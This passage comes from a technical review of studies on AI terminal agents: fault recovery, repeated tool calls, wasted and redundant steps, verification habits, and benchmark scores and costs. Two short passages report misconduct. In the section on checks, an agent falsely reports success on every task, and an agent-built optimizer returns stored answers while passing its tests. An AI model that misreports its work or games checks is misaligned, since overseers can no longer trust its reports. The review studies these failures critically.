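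Each fault could be permanent, transient (affecting a single call) or intermittent. The study used two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three frameworks: the planning loop of the benchmark MCP-Bench, OpenAI's Agents SDK, and LangChain. Each model and framework pair ran 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions (no injector, an injector that changed nothing, and an injector that caused faults), for a total of 1,350 runs ("cells" in the paper). Each run could last up to 3,000 seconds, with a limit of 40 rounds in the planning loop, 40 turns in the Agents SDK, and 25 steps in LangChain (about 12 cycles of model and tools).

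Faults lowered the average task score, which another model assigned, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model was no more resilient. It finished 91.1 percent of its runs under faults, compared with 95.6 percent for the smaller one, though chance could explain that difference. The two models also kept about the same fraction of their fault-free scores, with an estimated difference of −0.009. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so a moderate benefit from size remains possible. LangChain lost the least of the three frameworks, but the evidence for this is borderline.

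The lack of a size benefit is less surprising given that all but 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were permanent, and a permanent fault affected every later tool call in the run. If every tool returns an error, even a larger model can't recover. Li's results suggest that the model matters more when recovery is possible. Differences between models accounted for 53 percent of the explained variation in duplicates when a check could reveal what had happened, but only 8 percent when it couldn't.

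The agents' behavior probably carries over to shells better than their scores do. After a failed call, the agents switched tools in 57 percent of cases, stopped using tools in 22 percent and called the same tool again in 21 percent. In 38 runs, the agent called a failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest series had 12 retries. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the model never distinguished a permanent fault from a temporary one. It kept adjusting the parameters of calls that had failed with access-denied errors.

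An agent with a shell has more ways to work around a fault than the agents in this study had. It can read a log, inspect the process that holds a lock or use a different program. The study also included almost no temporary faults, so it provides little evidence of how well increasingly long delays between retries work.

### Detecting loops

A harness can check for repeated tool calls. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) looked for the same tool call with the same arguments in three or more consecutive turns, and found this in 12.4 percent of one model's runs. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) define a loop as any call that repeats an earlier call and returns the same result. They tested agents on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, with a harness that summarized the agent's history when it became long. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed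 48 percent of the runs with a loop and 12 percent of those without.

Shortening an agent's history makes loops more common. The small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of runs with its full history and in 57.3 percent with summaries. With the record of its latest call removed, the model repeated that call 48.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent when the record was kept. Routine server tasks are usually short enough for the agent to keep its full history.

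Loops are partly a symptom of other problems. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had later broken a loop. The share of runs with loops fell from 57.3 to 6.1 percent, and the average run shortened from 15 steps to fewer than 5, but the success rate rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 percent. The success rates of two larger Qwen models rose by about seven percentage points each. On Terminal-Bench, the training reduced unproductive duplicate calls from 16.6 to 6.9 per task.

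A harness can respond to a repeated call without retraining the model, either by blocking the call or by sending the model a message. When Chen and colleagues blocked duplicates, Qwen3-8B still proposed one in 71.3 percent of tasks, about as often as before. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for genetic data analysis in which a message ended 12 of 14 loops. But in *Wink* (2026), a study of coding agents that received corrections, agents most often failed to recover because they ignored the correction, which happened in 37 percent of the cases examined. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) combined loop warnings with shorter tool results and safer commands. The number of programming tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169, but the experiment doesn't show how much the warnings contributed.

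Another option is to bring in a stronger model. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, tested this in text games with a fast model that chooses actions without writing out its reasoning. When the fast model was about to take the same action in the same observed state for a third time, a language model took over for two actions. In a game of household tasks, this raised success from 77.6 to 98.6 percent on average, while forcing the fast model to pick a different action raised it to 88.8 percent. In a cooking game, some actions can't be undone, so an irreversible mistake may already have happened by the time a loop appears. There the combination reached 84.1 percent, about ten points less than language models playing alone.

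Comparing the state as well as the command matters on a server too. Running `nginx -t` after each of three edits is ordinary debugging even if the error stays the same, and requesting a page repeatedly while a service starts is waiting. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts repeated failures only when they occur "without meaningful changes, new information, or necessary waiting between attempts". Simple rules have trouble with this distinction. *CURA* (2026) tested one on agents operating a desktop, and it agreed with human reviewers on 12 of 15 long runs. The rule flagged legitimate repetitive work, such as formatting table cells one by one, and missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches.

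### How often agents recover

Successful runs often include failed commands. In a study of 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs by seven models from 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that the agent recovered from at least one error in 71 percent of the 610 successful runs. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74 and 72 percent). However, agents acted on at least one signal in 92 percent of the successful runs, but did so before it was too late in only 37 percent of the failed ones.

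The same annotations suggest that repairing the wrong problem wasted more steps in total than repeating the same approach. After the point from which no failed run recovered, 15 percent of the failed runs mainly repeated the same approach, which accounted for 29 percent of the wasted steps. Another 24 percent mainly repaired the wrong problem, which accounted for 39 percent. A detector that looks for identical commands would miss many of these mistaken repairs, because each attempt can look new.

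Training can improve recovery. Xie and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters to continue from its own failed attempts, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.2 to 34.8 percent, compared with 28.0 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. Even after the recovery training, the model recovered from at most 32 percent of errors in planning, implementation, checking or resource management. It did better with invalid commands and wrong arguments, where the error message often identifies the problem.

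Running a command can be the most efficient way to test whether it will work. `apt-get install -y nginx` returns an error if the package database is locked, and the agent can safely rerun it after the lock clears. If one installation in twenty encounters a lock, an agent that uses a separate turn to check for locks before each installation takes twenty extra turns to avoid one failed command.

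## Unnecessary steps: repeated reading, extra checking and detours

A separate check for a package lock is clearly unnecessary, because `apt-get` performs the same check itself. Other turns are harder to judge, and a count of turns or tokens does not distinguish useful checks from redundant ones. In the longer nginx route, the agent successfully requested the page in turn 13. In turn 14 it listed the open ports, which showed only that something was listening on port 8080, and the page request had already established that. In turn 15 it checked with systemd whether nginx would start at boot, a requirement that nothing else in the run had covered, since the agent never ran `systemctl enable`.

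### Waste as removable content

*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines waste as content that someone could delete from a trajectory without losing useful work. A long run may therefore contain less waste than a short one. The paper describes four kinds of waste, shown here with invented examples from the nginx task.

| Kind | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
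| Restating | Repeats information already in its context | Writes out the instruction again before each command |
| Duplicate fetching | Retrieves unchanged information that it already has | Prints `site.conf` twice with no edit in between |
| Padding | Writes text that doesn't advance the task | Announces that it will now test the configuration |
| Detour | Tries something that turns out to be unnecessary | Starts nginx by hand, then switches to systemd |

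Zeng and colleagues classify restating, duplicate fetching and padding as strict waste. They count detours separately because exploration can be reasonable at the time even if it turns out not to help.

A language-model judge reads the complete trajectory without being told whether the run succeeded, and copies out word for word every passage that could be cut. It also names the later turns that depend on what remains. Software then searches the trajectory for these quotations, which exposes any that the judge invented, and counts their tokens. Under the judge's instructions, a repeated check is necessary if the agent has changed something since the previous check. Running `nginx -t` again after an edit is therefore necessary, while rereading an unchanged file is duplicate fetching.

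The researchers ran six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on benchmarks of customer service, software repair and general tool use, none of which tests system administration. The judge marked about 18 percent of the output tokens as waste, and detours were the largest part of it for almost every model. The share varied more between benchmarks than between models, and was generally highest on MCP-Atlas, where agents have to navigate many unfamiliar tools.

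The 18 percent covers only the text the model writes. The total cost also includes rereading the output of unnecessary commands, so the 18 percent is not a share of that cost.

### Testing the judge by deletion

A passage that a judge marks as useless can still help the model that wrote it, so Zeng and colleagues deleted the marked passages and observed the effect. They used Kimi K3, which exposes its full reasoning, on MCP-Atlas and the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

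In one test, they deleted the strict waste from the beginning of a run and let the agent continue from there.

| Benchmark | Deletion point | Solved originally | Solved after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | A quarter of the way | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Halfway | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Three quarters of the way | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| MCP-Atlas | After turn 1 | 75.3% | 65.6% |
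| MCP-Atlas | After turn 2 | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| MCP-Atlas | After turn 3 | 71.8% | 73.2% |

The drop after the first turn on MCP-Atlas is unlikely to be chance, since nine tasks went from solved to unsolved and none went the other way. The deletion there removed nearly half of what the model had written. Repeating the request may help a model plan even though it adds no information. If so, short administration tasks would be sensitive to this kind of pruning, because the first turn makes up much of the run.

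The researchers also sampled 16 next actions with the marked reasoning in place and 16 without it. Deleting the marked reasoning made a statistically significant difference to the choice of action in 3.0 percent of turns on SWE-bench Verified and 10.5 percent on MCP-Atlas. Deleting all earlier reasoning did so in 25.0 percent and 37.9 percent of turns, respectively. About 5 percent of turns would meet the significance threshold by chance, so the effect of deleting the marked reasoning on SWE-bench Verified was at most very small.

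Finally, they pruned the reasoning while the agent was working. At each turn, a judge deleted repetition and padding, and the model then rewrote its reply and tool call from the shortened reasoning.

| Reasoning deleted | SWE-bench Verified solved | MCP-Atlas solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Restating and padding (41% and 46%) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Performance largely held up, but the judge deleted only reasoning, not commands, so the result doesn't show that an agent could skip 41 percent of its turns. The test also doesn't measure a saving, because the model had already written the deleted text and the judge had to read it. A saving would require a model that doesn't write that text at all.

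### Reasoning effort and harness design

Many providers let users choose how much a model reasons before it acts. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi K3 on the same tasks at four of these settings. Switching from no reasoning to low effort slightly improved success and cut total token use by 1.48 million. Without reasoning, the model did much of its thinking in its visible replies. On two sets of tasks, its replies and tool calls contained about 12 times as many tokens as they did at low effort.

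High effort used another 0.99 million tokens and raised success from 69.7 to 78.4 percent. Maximum effort used 0.80 million more with no measurable gain. On tasks the model solved at both settings, maximum effort cost 1.62 times as much as high effort, but the judged share of waste rose only from 23.7 to 24.9 percent. The judge considered most of the additional work useful, but it didn't change the outcome. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of reasoning spent on verification grew more with effort than that of any other activity. Maximum effort is therefore a doubtful default for a task like the nginx installation, although this study didn't test it on a server.

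The harness also affected how much unnecessary work agents did. At the same effort level, Kimi K3 wrote more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another. Some of the waste had simple causes. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenCode, Kimi Code CLI and OpenClaw started the shell in the wrong Python environment, so programs failed to load their libraries and agents kept retrying. Kimi Code CLI also offered the model a timeout value that its own software rejected. The number of tools in a harness did not predict how much the agent wasted.

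Another experiment showed that the measure can miss wasted work. When the researchers cut off internet access, agents kept retrying installations and looking for other ways to reach the missing resources. They wrote much more, but a smaller share of it was judged wasteful because each retry seemed reasonable by itself. An agent trying to install nginx on a server with no outside connection could do the same. A harness that includes the missing connection in the model's input, and ends the run if the task can't continue without it, would avoid this wasted work.

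### Observe, act, verify

Successful agents look at a machine far more often than they change it. In *FACET*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempt about 6,000 generated terminal tasks in Terminus 2 and analyzed the 1,270 successful trajectories, which averaged about 12 turns and 31 commands. Of the commands, 84.7 percent read, searched, listed or checked something. The file-printing command `cat` accounted for 46.4 percent, although agents also use it to write files.

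In 95.6 percent of runs, the agent only observed in its first turn. After a turn in which it only made changes, it only observed in the next turn in 53.1 percent of cases and only made more changes in 28.7 percent. The researchers describe this as an observe-act-verify loop. In the nginx task, an agent follows this loop when it checks whether nginx is installed, writes the configuration and then runs `nginx -t`. Observation turns led directly to another observation turn in 55.6 percent of cases.

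Shi and colleagues warn that the pattern doesn't show which behavior causes success. They did not compare these commands with those of failed runs, which may contain just as much observation. They report that 54 percent of the unsuccessful runs missed only one or two of the test's requirements, out of an average of about 23 per task. Often the agent had done the main work but left a wrong value in a field or omitted a secondary file. Comparing the result with each line of the instruction would probably catch more of these errors than looking at the main output again.

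### Checks that can change the next action

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap*, concluded from eight projects in which agents developed algorithms for chip-design software that useful checks were those that changed the next decision. In one project, a program meant to optimize circuits was returning stored solutions, but it passed hundreds of tests showing that its output circuits worked. Testing it on inputs missing from the store exposed the problem, which more of the same tests would not have done.

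The same thing can happen with nginx if an agent writes `site.conf` but forgets to restart the running service. `systemctl status nginx` reports an active service no matter how many times the agent runs it, but requesting the page on port 8080 reveals the error immediately.

Cost matters as well as relevance. Let p be the probability that a check reveals a problem that the agent would otherwise miss and can still fix. Let L be the cost of leaving the problem in place and c the cost of the check. The check is worthwhile if:

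```
p * L > c
```

On Claude Fable 5.2, an additional turn in the 25-turn nginx run costs about 3 cents with caching. If a broken website would cost $15 of somebody's time, a check pays for itself when it catches such a fault more than once in 500 runs. Requesting the page easily meets that standard. Repeating the request a second later is unnecessary, because the chance of catching a fault that the first request missed is close to zero.

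Removing checks indiscriminately would be a mistake because agents' claims of success are unreliable. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 reported success on every task, but manual verification confirmed success on only 57 percent of them. Such an agent needs better checks, and perhaps more of them.

### Why agents look more than they need to

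Agents take extra steps partly because they often know nothing about the machine. An administrator who set up a server last month remembers which Linux version it runs and where the website is, but an agent has to find out. This helps explain why nearly all the successful terminal runs began by observing and why detours were common on MCP-Atlas. Much of this reading is necessary the first time, though a short description of the server in the instruction could replace some of it if somebody keeps the description up to date.

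Agents also look again because they didn't see enough the first time. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues studied 1,200 software-repair trajectories and looked for three kinds of repetition: rereading code the agent had already retrieved, writing nearly the same script again, and rerunning tests without changing the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model, this repetition accounted for 6.9 percent of the cost in Claude Code and 21.2 percent in mini-SWE-agent.

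The two harnesses return different information after an edit. Claude Code's editing tool shows the model the changed text. In mini-SWE-agent the model edits files with shell commands such as `sed -i`, which may print nothing. This matters in administration, where a typical edit looks like this:

```
sed -i 's/listen 80;/listen 8080;/' /etc/nginx/conf.d/site.conf
```

The command returns 0 even if the file doesn't contain `listen 80;`, so a return value of 0 doesn't confirm that it changed the file. Reading the file afterward is sensible, but the agent can add `grep -n listen /etc/nginx/conf.d/site.conf` to the same tool call to show the relevant line.

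Cut-off or unclear test output had a similar effect, because agents reran the tests to recover the missing part. In a problem specific to Claude Code, sub-agents returned summaries instead of the code they had read, so the main agent often opened the same files again. This accounted for half of Claude Code's repeated reading.

Hu and colleagues then tried to change these habits by giving the agents seven general rules, such as to reuse information already in the context, to revise saved scripts instead of rewriting them, and to repeat a test only after a change or new evidence. The rules lowered cost by 7.9 to 41.7 percent in six of eight combinations of agent and benchmark. Success fell 1.5 percentage points in one combination, the only drop larger than normal variation. Longer lists of specific rules, which agents had derived from their own trajectories, lowered cost by at most 22.3 percent.

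Removing repeated steps doesn't always save money. A tool that searches a program's structure reduced repeated reading in Claude Code by more than 75 percent, but the cost on one benchmark rose by 12.2 percent. The tool's results were long, and the main model took over work that a cheaper sub-agent had done before.

Training is also a plausible explanation, though there is less direct evidence for it. If training rewards only a successful final state, extra checks carry no penalty, so even a tiny chance of catching an error makes them worthwhile. Models can also learn the habit by imitating other models. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared four models on terminal tasks that all of them had solved. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3.8 turns and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 7.3. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on 8,100 trajectories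 from each. It scored 15.5 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after learning from Claude and 20.6 percent after learning from DeepSeek, although Claude was by far the better agent.

Part of the difference was that DeepSeek more often read a file or directory before changing it. Excluding the turns with these observations from training lowered the student's score from 20.6 to 17.2 percent, while excluding a matched number of turns with other observations lowered it only to 19.7 percent. Length by itself did not help, since training on the longest successful runs on a set of hard tasks produced a slightly weaker model than training on the shortest ones. A developer who chooses training data by the student's success would therefore favor runs with more inspection, and the student may learn to inspect more.

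Rewarding success doesn't necessarily produce long runs, however. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most benchmark tasks of the four models and also took the fewest turns, although a turn in Terminus 2 can contain several commands. Developers can also include brevity in the score. A rubric in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) penalizes coding agents both for making many low-value tool calls and for leaving checks to the user. None of these experiments compares the same model trained with and without a penalty for length, which would be the clearest test of the explanation.

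### When instructions demand the checks

Some agents check too much because they follow written instructions to do so. A skill is a file of reusable instructions that a harness can load into the context when a task seems to match. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with a skill, with a similar skill or without one. It counted a skill run as an efficiency regression if both it and the comparison run solved the task, the skill run used more time and more tokens, and at least one of the two more than doubled. The paper assigned each of 182 regressions to its main cause.

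| Main source of the extra cost | Regressions |
|---|---|
| Excessive verification | 67 |
| Skill text or reference material in the context | 46 |
| Heavier construction procedure | 30 |
| Installing or repairing dependencies | 22 |
| Excessive exploration | 17 |

Dong and colleagues classify 114 cases as excessive procedure, which covers excessive verification, construction and exploration. They selected runs that a skill had already made much more expensive. Excessive verification accounts for 67 of the 182 cases, making it the most common reason that a skill makes a successful run much slower, but this is not the share of ordinary runs with too many checks. Zhu and colleagues cite the 114 and 67 cases as evidence that software agents do too much procedural work, which is a broader claim than the original study supports.

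Only the skill differed between the paired runs, so comparing them gives stronger evidence of a cause than counting commands would. Because the runs in a pair can still differ by chance, the researchers required a large increase.

Zhu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which another group varied the instructions. Encouraging GPT-5.2 to write tests raised its output tokens by 19.8 percent but did not change the number of tasks it solved, 359 of 500. Discouraging new test files cut input tokens by 49.0 percent for a Kimi model and 32.9 percent for a DeepSeek model. Their success rates also fell, by 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points, probably because a few of the omitted tests would have been useful.

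Of the four explanations, poor observation and instructions to verify have the best support, because researchers tested these by changing the harness or the instructions while keeping the main model the same. They are also the easiest for an administrator to act on. A company's nginx instructions might require the agent to inspect the service, ports, logs and firewall after every change. Dong and colleagues recommend matching verification to the size and uncertainty of the change. After editing the site's port, the agent would then test the configuration and request a page, and would read the logs only if one of those checks failed.

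### Comparisons with human step counts

The most direct comparisons with people come from graphical interfaces. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) gives a short human route for each of 369 desktop tasks, counting every click or text entry as a step. Two graduate students compiled the routes and checked that they worked. Operating-system tasks took an average of 3.9 steps, or 2.0 if actions that a person could perform from the same view of the screen counted as one.

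The abstract of *OSWorld-Human* puts the best agents at 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Other versions of the abstract give 1.4 to 2.7 times and 1.5 to 2.4 times. The higher figures are not ratios of step counts. They come from dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4 percent, by its efficiency scores of 15.6 percent for single actions and 9.6 percent for grouped ones. The score is:

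```
score = average of (human steps / agent steps, or 0 if the task failed)
        * (1 - average steps in failed tasks / step limit)
```

The second factor lowers an agent's score when it spends steps on tasks it fails. An agent that matched the human step count on every task it solved would still appear to take 2.7 times as many steps if its failed runs used 62 percent of the limit. The figures therefore show that the agents were inefficient overall, but not how many extra steps they took on the tasks they solved.

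One of the tasks was an ordinary administrative job, creating a user who could log in over SSH but access only one folder. Agent S2 succeeded after 50 steps and more than 40 minutes. Another agent, GTA1, took 54 steps and almost twice as long. Both used OpenAI models from 2025 and worked from screenshots, so their times are weak evidence of how long a current agent would take in a shell.

Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) separate success from efficiency more clearly in *ComponentBench*. They recorded a person completing 2,910 short tasks with web-page components such as date pickers and sliders, usually in two or three steps. Gemini 3 Flash, given a screenshot and a text description of the page, solved 89.6 percent of the tasks, and 74.7 percent within the person's step count. The fastest combination of model and interface took 3.7 times as long as the person. An agent can take the same steps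 as a person and still be slower, because it has to call the model before each action.

No published benchmark appears to record how many commands or minutes a person needs for terminal administration tasks. The closest substitute is TerminalWorld's comparison of agents with reference solutions, which favors the humans. A fair comparison would give a person and an agent the same instruction on a server new to both, and count the exploring that each does.

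## What the benchmarks measure and how well agents score

Most terminal benchmarks score only the final state of the machine. An agent that reaches the right state in 40 commands gets the same credit as one that takes seven. Some benchmarks also report turns, time and cost, so readers can compare these across agents for each solved task.

### How a terminal benchmark works

A terminal benchmark runs each attempt in a fresh container and hides its tests from the agent. The tests run when the agent declares the task finished or runs out of time. For the nginx task, a test could request the page on port 8080 and compare it with the file in `/srv/site`. Most tasks have several tests, and in Terminal-Bench the agent must pass all of them to get any credit.

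A test can be too strict or too lenient. When Chu and colleagues built TerminalWorld, they tried every set of tests in three situations:

1. After the reference solution has run, all tests must pass.
2. On the untouched container, all tests must fail.
3. After an incomplete version of the solution, at least one test must fail.

If the incomplete nginx solution wrote `site.conf` but never restarted the server, a test that only looked for the file would wrongly pass it.

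Time limits affect scores too, because a slow model may run out of time on a task it could have solved. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and frontier models now rarely reach the limit.

### What the final state doesn't show

Tests of the final state don't show how the agent reached it, and they tend to miss side effects. TerminalWorld's second rule makes side effects harder to detect. It would exclude a separate test that an unrelated website still works, because that test would pass on the untouched container.

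A fresh container has no users who depend on it and no undocumented changes by earlier administrators. Red Hat's exam requires services set up by human administrators to start after a reboot, but this is hard to test in a container. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has copied the agent's output files to a separate container for testing, which makes cheating harder. This method works better for testing a database snapshot or a program than for testing a running service.

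TerminalWorld's containers had no network connection either, so an agent couldn't have downloaded nginx. TerminalWorld also excluded recordings in which people used full-screen editors such as `vim`.

### From 80,870 recordings to 200 checked tasks

Chu and colleagues collected 80,870 terminal recordings from the website asciinema and kept 9,492 after removing trivial, private, aimless and unsuitable ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each into a task, writing an instruction that describes the final state, and a cleaned-up script that reaches it. For 5,035 of these tasks, an agent then built a container in which the script ran successfully, and for 1,530 it wrote tests that met the three rules.

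Three of the researchers compared 150 of these tasks with the original recordings and, by majority vote, judged 90.7 percent of them faithful. The others usually omitted the recording's main purpose or presented an intermediate step as the goal.

The researchers checked another selection of 200 tasks by hand, running each reference solution step by step. They chose longer tasks that use more specialized tools. Thirty tasks in this Verified set (15 percent) involve system administration, and their reference solutions average 18.1 commands. The scores below therefore come from tasks that are harder than most everyday administration.

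| Model, in Terminus 2 | Solved | Turns | Minutes | Cost per pass | Tokens in failed runs, relative to successful ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.5% | 16.7 | 3.6 | $0.51 | 3.5 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 57.5% | 16.9 | 5.5 | $0.15 | 3.9 times |
| GLM 5.1 | 57.0% | 15.5 | 7.0 | $0.16 | 2.1 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.0% | 10.6 | 4.0 | $0.52 | 3.4 times |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 54.0% | 12.5 | 6.9 | $0.20 | 2.0 times |
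| GPT-5.5 | 53.5% | 14.8 | 3.0 | $0.94 | 14.1 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.0% | 20.1 | 9.4 | $0.17 | 1.5 times |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 49.0% | 27.5 | 9.3 | $0.11 | 2.7 times |

Claude's lead should be interpreted with some caution, because Claude models wrote the instructions and built the containers and tests. Tasks that those models couldn't complete within budget were excluded, which may have favored a related model.

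All eight models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer models have surpassed them. The table's data on costs and failures are therefore more useful than its ranking.

### Cost per pass

Cost per pass is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of tasks solved. If a successful attempt costs a on average and a failed one costs b, then:

```
cost per pass = a + b * (failed attempts / successful attempts)
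```

GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost 22 cents on average, about the same as Claude's, but its failed attempts averaged 93 cents. It succeeded 107 times and failed 82 times, so each solved task cost about 94 cents once the failures are included.

Across all models, failed attempts used 3.3 times as many tokens as successful ones and took 1.4 times as long. They made up 43 percent of the attempts but 63 percent of the cost. Without GPT-5.5, their share of the cost would have been about 56 percent.

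Chu and colleagues call this an "efficiency paradox", in which agents use more resources without getting closer to a solution. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern, since they take longer and fail more often. The figures therefore don't show how many successful runs an earlier cutoff would have stopped.

How many tokens failed runs use relative to successful ones also depends on the harness. GPT-5.5's failed runs used 14 times as many tokens as its successful ones in Terminus 2, but about 10 percent fewer in Codex CLI. Claude Opus 4.7's failed runs used 3.5 times as many in Terminus 2 and 1.4 times as many in Claude Code. A spending limit that stops most failing runs in one harness could therefore stop few in another.

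| Model | Harness | Solved | Solved, excluding harness errors | Turns | Minutes | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Terminus 2 | 62.5% | 64.8% | 16.7 | 3.6 | $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 58.0% | 60.7% | 18.0 | 6.0 | $0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | mini-SWE-agent | 52.0% | 59.8% | 17.1 | 3.9 | $0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 45.0% | 57.3% | 21.9 | 5.3 | $4.12 |
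| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminus 2 | 55.0% | 57.0% | 10.6 | 4.0 | $0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 56.0% | 59.6% | 41.5 | 6.3 | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | Terminus 2 | 53.5% | 56.6% | 14.8 | 3.0 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 48.5% | 56.1% | 29.3 | 1.6 | $1.33 |

The fourth column leaves out attempts in which the agent never started. Chu and colleagues had to install every harness except Terminus 2 inside each task's container. About a tenth of the tasks use old Linux versions whose package repositories are no longer maintained, so the installation often failed. OpenHands lost 43 of its 200 attempts to such errors. Leaving out these attempts narrows the gaps between the harnesses' scores, but the harnesses are then no longer compared on exactly the same tasks.

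The harness made a larger difference to cost. OpenHands used 1.6 times as many tokens per attempt as Terminus 2, but its cost per pass was eight times as high. Its tokens cost about $5.75 per million, compared with about 82 cents for Claude Code using the same model. Missing or ineffective prompt caching would explain most of that gap.

Cost per pass leaves out some of the work of using an agent on a real server. The benchmark's tests show which attempts failed, but on a real server an administrator has to check for failures and may also have to undo the changes a failed attempt made.

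### What went wrong in the failed runs

In 55.3 percent of the failed runs, the agent never used a specialized tool that the reference solution relied on. In one task, it had to produce a file in DjVu, a format for scanned documents. It spent 56 turns assembling the file's binary structure by hand and never tried `cjb2` or `djvumake`, which were already installed. An administrator new to the format would probably have searched the machine or the manual for "djvu" first.

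However, agents that failed without using the reference solution's tool didn't necessarily fail for that reason. Successful agents also used different commands from the people in the recordings. Their commands had a median overlap of 21.4 percent with the reference solution, measured as the number of shared commands divided by the number of distinct commands across both. In one task, the reference solution used `ettercap` to extract a password from recorded network traffic, while agents succeeded with `tshark` and Python. It's hard to say how much skipping the specialized tool matters without knowing how many successful runs also skipped it.

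In 66.4 percent of failed runs, the agent followed a sensible procedure but got a detail of the final state wrong. One agent ran `make -f Makefile-v5`, which selects a file of build instructions, when the task required `make build-v5`, which selects what to build. This percentage and the one for missing tools add up to more than 100, so some runs had both problems.

Longer procedures were harder. Tasks with more than 20 commands in the reference solution had pass rates between 25.0 and 41.2 percent, depending on how long the person had taken, while some groups of tasks with six to ten commands reached 70.6 percent. Pass rates also varied by type of work. The models averaged 87.5 percent on setting up development environments, which is close to routine administration, but only 39.3 percent on debugging and testing.

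### Does one benchmark predict another?

Chu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between eight models' scores on TerminalWorld and on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Eight models are too few to support their conclusion that Terminal-Bench scores are poor predictors of performance on real-world work. With the standard Fisher method, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.58 to 0.79, so the true correlation could be strongly positive, zero or negative.

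Single models also have a large influence on the result:

| Change to the data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Leave out GPT-5.5 | 0.57 |
| Leave out MiniMax M2.7 | −0.18 |
| Use GPT-5.5's Terminal-Bench score from Terminus 2 | 0.40 |

The last row corrects for a difference in test conditions. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7 percent on Terminal-Bench using Codex CLI at very high reasoning effort, but its TerminalWorld score came from Terminus 2 at medium effort. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the same model solved 73.2 percent of the tasks using Terminus 2, and substituting that score doubles the correlation.

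Five of the eight models also scored close together, solving between 53.5 and 57.5 percent of the 200 TerminalWorld tasks. That is a difference of eight tasks, so chance could easily reorder them. It remains unclear whether Terminal-Bench predicts performance on other terminal work.

### Terminal-Bench and its versions

Terminal-Bench 2.0 appeared in November 2025 with 89 tasks written and checked by hand. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* describes them as spanning three levels of difficulty and 16 categories, including software engineering, security, scientific computing and games. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* lists compiling code, training models and configuring systems as typical tasks.

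Many of the tasks therefore go well beyond administration. In one example from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), the agent must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The classifier has to fit in 150 megabytes and reach an accuracy of 0.62 on hidden data. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* describes a task from the original 2025 version, in which the agent fits two peaks in a laser measurement of graphene. Both tasks have a precise end state, but reaching it requires knowledge of machine learning or physics as well as Linux.

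Version 2.1 kept the 89 tasks and repaired 28 of them. Until October 2026, Vals AI ran nearly all models on it with the same harness, Terminus 2. The last column below shows the average cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Solved | Minutes | Cost per attempt | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.6% | 6.4 | $0.50 | $0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.3% | 4.6 | $1.34 | $1.54 |
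| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 8.3 | $3.07 | $3.61 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83.1% | 5.0 | $0.37 | $0.44 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.0% | 7.1 | $0.03 | $0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.5% | 13.6 | $1.98 | $2.89 |

Opus 4.7 is the best model on TerminalWorld, but its successor, Opus 5.5, solves more tasks in less than half the time and at a quarter of the cost.

GPT-6 Luna has by far the lowest cost per pass of these six models, but it fails more than twice as often as Opus 5.5. Opus costs 47 cents more per attempt and fails about 15 fewer times per 100 attempts. Opus is therefore cheaper on these tasks if each failure costs more than about $3.20 to find and repair.

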